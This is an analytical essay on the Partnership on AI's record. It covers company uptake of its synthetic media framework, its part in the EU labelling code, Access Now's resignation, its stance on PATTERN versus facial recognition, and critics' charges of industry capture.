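TikTok is probably the best example of a company changing its product with the framework's help. According to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, the company used the framework as a reference for possible harms and responded to its advice on disclosure. TikTok also mentioned the labelling tool when it praised the framework in March 2024. TikTok (2025) announced that it had since become a sponsor of PAI and joined two of PAI's steering committees, so its later praise is less independent.

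D-ID gave the framework the most specific credit. In Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*, the company said the guidance had led it to work closely with victims' families, domestic violence experts and a law firm. OpenAI was much vaguer on the same occasion, calling the framework "beneficial" for addressing global challenges.

Companies that support PAI's framework may change their practices for reasons other than its guidance. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* says that Meta's original label appeared even on images with minor AI edits, which surprised many creators. Meta then chose a less specific label. The framework recommends accurate disclosure, but the pressure to change the label came from creators.

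Supporters can also apply the framework and reach opposite decisions. The BBC used AI face-swapping to hide the identities of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, and told viewers so in the narration and captions. CBC News considered using AI for the same purpose but decided against it because the broadcaster could not guarantee the result would meet its standards. Both decisions are defensible. The framework helped each broadcaster consider consent and disclosure, but did not determine whether to use the tool.

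There is less evidence that PAI's other guidance has changed what companies do. PAI's timeline records that Google DeepMind adopted PAI's recommendations on data enrichment, the human work of preparing and checking training data, in 2022, but it does not record what changed for the workers. The timeline also records that Meta cited PAI's publication norms that year when it released OPT-175B, a large language model. The citation does not establish that the norms changed how Meta released the model.

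PAI's timeline lists government citations of its work in the White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights and, in 2024, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Labor and other US bodies. The White House cited PAI's work on documenting machine learning systems. These citations suggest that officials read PAI's work, but a citation may support a rule or only provide background.

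### The EU's code on AI-generated content

PAI had a more direct route into policy in Europe. The European Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Independent experts wrote it through a multistakeholder process. Companies may choose whether to sign the code, but the duties behind it are law. Those duties start to apply on 2 August 2026, and signatories will be able to use the code to demonstrate compliance once the Commission and the EU's AI Board approve it (European Commission, 2026).

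PAI joined the working groups and, in *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice*, argued for three layers of marking: watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprints, which let someone match a file against a stored record. The draft code required at least two. PAI also wanted a common icon for labels and limits on who could use detection tools, since open access could help people learn to evade them.

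A later draft moved away from the framework on at least one point. The first draft recommended marking at the level of the AI model, in line with the framework's advice to builders, but the later draft dropped this. PAI accepted that such a rule could burden small and open-source developers, but it was concerned that an idea with "broad buy-in in 2023 from key players" had been dropped after only a short period of discussion.

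PAI does not say who wanted the change, so blaming the framework's supporters would be unfair. A company that accepts "best efforts" in voluntary guidance has not agreed to the same idea in a code that helps it prove compliance with the law. PAI's account covers only the drafts, and other groups, including WITNESS, made similar recommendations. The safest grade for the EU code is participation, which is weaker evidence of influence than a citation.

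### The case for the process

The argument from buy-in is especially persuasive for synthetic media because no company can make disclosure work alone. A platform can read a mark only if the builder of the AI tool has added one. Bumble and TikTok wrote in their case studies that wider use of such marks would help them, and several companies that could add them, including Adobe and OpenAI, were in the same group.

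Each supporter published one case study, which is also evidence of buy-in because no law required it. But the supporters had volunteered, and some were already committed to the idea. Adobe had founded an initiative on content authenticity in 2019, and Truepic's business depends on authentication. Their cooperation is little evidence of how a reluctant company would behave.

The main evidence on legitimacy comes from WITNESS, which wrote in February 2023 that it had taken part from the start. It said it joined to raise threats that at-risk communities had identified in its workshops in Brazil, sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and elsewhere. WITNESS valued the framework for giving everyone in the chain responsibilities, so that viewers would not have to spot fakes unaided and creators would not take all the blame. It also gained a reference point for lobbying technology companies.

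This is good evidence that a civil society group can gain something from the process, but weaker evidence that the people at risk had a fair say, because WITNESS spoke for them and was one of ten launch supporters. WITNESS wrote that the most vulnerable communities remained far from where companies make decisions about technology, and that the framework did not replace legislation.

PAI also argues that the duty to report partly makes up for the lack of enforcement. A published case, such as OpenAI's account of its withdrawn text classifier, at least gives critics who call such guidance toothless something specific to examine. For this to work over time, supporters have to keep reporting, and PAI has to let outsiders press them for details. PAI said in 2024 that it hoped to give civil society groups that role in future.

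### The progress tracker and yearly report

In July 2026 PAI announced a successor of sorts, made up of the Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record their actions, progress and results, and a yearly report called *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress* (Partnership on AI, 2026). Chief executive Rebecca Finlay said the field has plenty of principles but lacks "proof". PAI invites the contributors, and early ones include BBC StoryWorks. The public will get access in spring 2027.

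The hub will collect organisations' accounts of their own actions, as the case studies did. The report is supposed to assess whether those actions produce results, using a method guided by a working group from inside and outside PAI's membership. PAI calls the assessment independent, although its partners are helping to fund the work and it will presumably assess some of them.

An earlier PAI project suggests what the report could do. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) measured how well 13 organisations publicly documented the effects of their large general-purpose models, and found uneven progress. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya wrote it after reviewing over 150 documents and web pages, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), so they did not have to rely on companies to submit cases. But they measured disclosure,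 and a company can document a harm well without reducing it.

For synthetic media, the new report could measure conduct more directly by testing what share of a builder's images carry a working mark, how often the mark survives uploading to a platform, and how often the platform then displays a correct label. Repeating the tests each year would show whether these rates had improved. Learning whether PAI's guidance had helped would also require results from before a company adopted it, or from similar companies that never did.

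## Criticism of the process and the replies to it

The digital rights organisation Access Now resigned from PAI in October 2020, about a year after joining. It had said on joining that it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights, and that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards. PAI does not enforce its guidance, so the two organisations' aims differed from the start.

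### Access Now's complaints

Access Now made three complaints in its resignation letter. It said that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI, and that it had found no evidence that PAI had changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also said that PAI's outputs were of little use to a group that wanted governments to ban some technologies.

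The complaint that civil society's role was shrinking is hard to check, because the letter contains no figures or examples. More than half of PAI's 100 or so members at the time were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat, but PAI rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to its papers.

The complaint about companies comes from one member, Access Now, and covers one year. It deserves some weight because Access Now had been in the meetings, unlike most of PAI's critics.

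The complaint about outputs has less to do with how well PAI ran its process. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments, red lines, and an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. It attributed the problem to "radically differing views between stakeholders" and accepted that PAI could not align its outputs with Access Now's positions. A fairer process would not have fixed this, because the companies that sold the technology would still have disagreed.

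### The reply from PAI's director

Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She hoped its work with companies would produce results over the next year. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in the Deepfake Detection Challenge as an example of progress. She also said PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with those issues, but declined to name the companies.

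This is a weak answer to the letter. Helping with a competition to detect fake video is useful, but it doesn't necessarily mean a company consults civil society more than before. The unnamed examples may be better, but nobody outside PAI can check them. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to discuss their failings, but it also leaves PAI with little evidence to show what the discussions achieved.

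Lyons thought PAI needed another year, but she left before it was over. *Leadership Transitions at the Partnership on AI* (Horvitz, 2020) announced in December 2020 that she would leave at the end of January and that Rebecca Finlay would become acting director. Lyons was right that PAI needed more time, but a year was too optimistic, since the main company changes linked to its guidance came in 2022 or later. None of those changes shows companies consulting civil society systematically, which Access Now had asked for.

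### Facial recognition

PAI did work on facial recognition before the resignation. It published an explainer, *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), after workshops that ran from September 2019 to January 2020.

A facial recognition system turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares it with stored templates of known people. It gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a possible match if the score is above a threshold that people choose. A lower threshold produces more false matches, while a higher one makes the system miss more genuine matches. PAI warned that the score does not measure how certain a match is, and that the same score from Microsoft's and Amazon's systems may not mean the same thing. It also listed questions for policymakers to ask, such as whether the people in the database consented and whether another method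 could achieve the same goal.

Even someone who wants to ban facial recognition needs to understand how it works. PAI's example for lawmakers was San Francisco, which had to revise its ban after accidentally outlawing the iPhones it had given to city employees.

PAI placed policy recommendations outside the paper's scope, but its definitions still have consequences for policy. PAI excluded systems that estimate someone's age, race, gender or emotional state, because they do not try to identify the person. That is a reasonable technical distinction, but a ban that copied the definition would leave those systems legal.

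Civil society groups liked the explainer. In Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), Access Now welcomed it as "an important contribution to the debate" and repeated its call for red lines. Anna Bacciarelli of Amnesty International said PAI's meetings had been essential to Amnesty's own analysis. Access Now later objected, apparently to the lack of stronger follow-up rather than to the paper itself.

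PAI's members were on opposite sides of the debate over facial recognition. The ACLU, Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers. Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact and would not always be in the best position to take a stance. In June 2020, during large protests in the US, Amazon and Microsoft, with no PAI recommendation to follow, announced temporary moratoriums on selling facial recognition to police.

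### PATTERN and when PAI takes a stance

PAI was much firmer that spring about PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether federal prisoners in the US will be arrested again. On 26 March 2020, Attorney General William Barr listed PATTERN scores among the factors for deciding whom to move from prison to home confinement during the pandemic. Prisoners who scored above the lowest risk level were not to get priority.

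In April, PAI published an issue brief against using PATTERN to decide which prisoners to send home early during the pandemic. Its summary, *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*, makes several technical objections. PATTERN's general score treats the risk of rearrest, largely for low-level crimes, as danger to the public. Nobody had developed or validated the tool for that purpose. It also ignores illness, so a young prisoner with lung disease and a record of minor offences would not get priority. According to PAI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*, an earlier version gave the lowest risk score to 30% of white men but only 7% of African American men.

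This stance did not come from a consensus of partners. PAI's staff and research fellows write its issue briefs, and this one had the usual disclaimer. The lack of consensus on police use of facial recognition made it harder for PAI to speak for its partners, but PAI could still have published a staff paper against it in the same way.

PAI's reasons for taking a position on PATTERN but not on banning facial recognition can only be inferred. The PATTERN brief applied PAI's 2019 report on risk assessment tools. The question was also narrower, since PAI opposed one use of one tool and allowed that PATTERN might be useful for its original purpose of guiding prison programmes. Whether to ban facial recognition depends more on values, such as how much privacy people should give up for security.

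There is also a commercial explanation. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, observed in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that none of the major companies in PAI sold risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft all operated in the facial recognition market. PATTERN is a prison tool, but opposing it probably cost PAI's large corporate donors as little as opposing pretrial tools did.

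Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. The commercial explanation would be weaker if PAI opposed a product that a major partner sells. PAI's later *Call on International AI Community and Policymakers to Ensure Privacy Rights* comes a little closer to this by asking for less collection, selling and consolidation of personal data, which some partners' businesses depend on. But a company can accept a general request more easily than opposition to one of its products.

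The lesson for anyone running a similar process is to decide in advance when staff may publish under their own name, so that the question doesn't first come up when a powerful member has something to lose.

### Other departures

Access Now is the only civil society group known to have issued a public statement of protest when it resigned. In December 2018, Ochigame and three colleagues urged the MIT Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, to withdraw the lab from PAI, but it stayed.

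EFF was on an older list of the Partnership on AI's partners but is missing from its later listing of nonprofits. The omission is not evidence of a protest, since a list can leave out current partners, as the older one did with Google and Facebook, both founders. EFF also gave its reasons when it left another multistakeholder group in protest, the Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy. It said it had lost confidence that the corporate members could speak freely about their own security systems after the revelations about US National Security Agency surveillance.

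Several groups with a record of criticising technology companies have stayed in the Partnership on AI (PAI). PAI still listed the ACLU, the AI Now Institute and the free expression group ARTICLE 19 in 2025, and its 2026 listing included WITNESS and Upturn, a US group that works on technology and justice. New nonprofits have also joined, including Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems. Their membership suggests that they find PAI worth some of their time, though staying costs them little money because PAI lists no annual contribution for nonprofits. Membership does not mean that they endorse PAI's guidance.

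Baidu, the only Chinese member, left in 2020 and gave a financial reason. IndiaAI quoted Baidu's statement that it shared PAI's vision and was discussing a renewal. Some observers connected the exit with tension between the US and China. Baidu is a company, and neither explanation for its exit bears on whether civil society gets a fair say.

### Is the process too slow?

PAI's speed depends heavily on who has to agree. Its staff published the PATTERN brief within five weeks of Barr's memo. Even so, a civil rights coalition that included the ACLU was faster. The coalition's letter to Barr, published by Upturn (2020), is dated 3 April, eight days after the memo.

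Work that involved many partners took longer. The facial recognition explainer came out five months after the first workshop, and by then San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, had passed bans. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and PAI's white paper on publication norms followed in May 2021. By then, researchers had written impact statements for an entire NeurIPS conference without PAI's advice on how to write them.

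Lyons replied that nobody can rush a process that seeks consensus among people with very different views. This is a fair defence when norms need the buy-in of thousands of researchers, but a poor one when a decision is due in weeks. PAI's record suggests that a short staff paper is better for urgent decisions, and the longer process for norms that should last.

Legislation can be even slower. PAI released its draft guidance for foundation models in October 2023. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, took effect more than two years later, in January 2026.

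### Does voluntary guidance have enough force?

Unlike PAI's guidance, California's SB 53 is enforceable. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that ignores PAI's guidance risks bad publicity at most, and perhaps not even that, because PAI does not check whether companies follow it.

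SB 53 is narrower than PAI's guidance, however. The law is mainly about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, while the guidance also deals with smaller developers, the pay of data workers and wider effects on society. The law also leaves much of the content of each framework to the company that writes it, so a developer could comply by making fairly modest promises and keeping them.

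Voluntary guidance can help fill that gap. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate standards and industry best practices into their frameworks. If a developer adopted part of PAI's guidance in its framework, that part could become enforceable. PAI could make this easier by writing more practices that an outsider can verify and fewer that call only for "best efforts".

*Democratising AI* (2023) describes PAI's work on generative AI as "initial non-binding agreements", which is about right. Some of PAI's supporters, such as WITNESS, want regulation as well. The more serious worry is that voluntary guidance gives lawmakers a reason to wait. That worry is reasonable, since PAI has urged a US agency to promote voluntary frameworks, but there is no good evidence that PAI's guidance has delayed a particular law.

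### Have companies captured PAI?

Ochigame's article in The Intercept is the most detailed inside account of PAI's work from a critic. According to the article, PAI's staff asked academic members in November 2018 to contribute to a statement for California's Judicial Council about Senate Bill 10, which also prompted the 2019 report. The staff wrote that there was "room to impact this legislation".

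Ochigame and colleagues at the Media Lab had concluded from their own research that courts should not use risk assessment tools at all. They thought the draft made the tools look acceptable by treating bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. One colleague wrote in an email that no nonprofit had any power in PAI and that the presence of groups such as the ACLU served a "legitimating function". Ito, the lab's director, told an investor that PAI would "water down stuff we try to say" against such algorithms.

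A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that do little harm to profits, or restrict or ban its use. Ochigame argues that technology companies promote "ethical AI" because it supports the first two options over restrictions or bans.

The emails are good evidence that informed members thought PAI had weakened their position, but not of why it had done so. PAI's staff were also hearing from experts who thought better tools might be acceptable, and a compromise between the two views would have looked watered down to Ochigame's group even if no company had taken part. The claim that nonprofits had no power is too strong, since they had held half the board seats since 2017.

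PAI did revise the text, adding that many experts thought it could never be just to detain someone on a risk score alone without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession". The finished report also gave jurisdictions the option to stop using the tools in detention decisions, a restriction that goes beyond a technical adjustment. But as Ochigame pointed out, PAI's major companies could easily accept this concession.

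*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's. From 1954, US tobacco companies funded independent scientists through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986, it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was sound, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking, and the people in charge refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. In a 1990 trial, the industry showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools it had funded as proof of its social responsibility.

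Abdalla and Abdalla present PAI as an institution similar to the tobacco council. If they are right, the industry's influence would show in which subjects PAI avoids, because the tobacco council could fund honest research and still serve the industry by choosing what to study. But their evidence about PAI consists of quotations from Ochigame's article and Access Now's letter, so it adds no new testimony. They also present an opinion from one colleague's email as something that PAI's non-corporate members in general had "realized". They say they cannot prove intent. Litigation revealed the tobacco companies' motives, but no comparable set of documents exists for PAI. They claim that industry money distorts research whatever the donor intends.

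PAI mainly replies that its rules limit what companies can do with their money and board seats. *Regulating Reality* (2025) adds that most partners have been civil society organisations since PAI began, and that many of them seek out companies to advance their work and improve its technical quality. The claim about a civil society majority is wrong about the founding, when all the members were companies, and a majority of partners is not the same as a majority of the people drafting. The claim that civil society organisations benefit from working with companies is more persuasive. Amnesty, a critic of companies, praised the facial recognition workshops, which gave it something it could use.

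In *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*, Romano (2017) suggested watching how much influence nonprofits would have on issues that conflicted with the companies' interests. By October 2020, PAI had taken no position on facial recognition. Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI had also produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power among technology companies and had formed no steering committee on it. A week earlier, a US House committee had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all PAI founders, were monopolies.

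PAI did have a new project on sharing the wealth from AI, and a young nonprofit cannot study everything. Still, these gaps fit a limited version of the capture charge, that PAI avoids some subjects because they would divide or offend its corporate members. There is much less evidence for the stronger version, that companies dictate what PAI writes. PAI could help settle the matter by publishing the topics it considers and rejects, with reasons.

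Abdalla and Abdalla favour sequestration, which means ending or severely limiting researchers' ties to industry, because they think disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. This is sensible advice for a body that is supposed to give lawmakers independent evidence, but PAI also has to persuade companies to change their practices, and it cannot do that without working with them. An official should therefore treat PAI's guidance as evidence of what companies and some of their critics can accept, and get independent advice as well.

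### Evidence from other industries

Other industries have used multistakeholder processes for longer. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) drew on a decade of research into 40 international initiatives that set standards in fields such as farming, fishing, mining and consumer goods. It concluded that the initiatives had failed to protect human rights, hold companies accountable or give victims a remedy. It also found that they were useful for learning, building trust and experimenting, and that they could produce good results where companies were committed to change but could do little when that commitment broke down.

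Several of the findings support complaints about PAI. Decisions were often slow, and delays favoured those who resisted change because civil society groups had less money and time for meetings. Civil society groups also withdrew from some initiatives because of inaction, ineffectiveness and the resources they consumed. Only 13% of the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body included affected people on it. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect.

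The comparison with PAI is imperfect because only one of the 40 initiatives was specific to technology, and all had some mechanism, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure, to give assurance that members complied. PAI has asked supporters of one framework for case studies but does not audit anyone. If initiatives with more oversight could not reliably protect people, there is little reason to expect PAI's guidance to do so. But PAI does not promise that protection, and most of its work is close to what MSI Integrity found such initiatives do well.

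The Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School carried a response in *Rethinking MSIs* arguing that it was too soon to give up on multistakeholder initiatives. MSI Integrity itself wanted governments to supplement them with binding rules, and pointed to initiatives that workers design for themselves, with legally enforceable standards. Some of these require companies to write the standards into their contracts.

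PAI could try this with the living wage for data workers that its checklist for the most advanced models already recommends. Only one of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives that MSI Integrity analysed required a living wage by a fixed date. If AI developers put PAI's recommendation into their contracts with data suppliers and gave workers a right to enforce it, the workers would no longer have to rely on the developers' goodwill.
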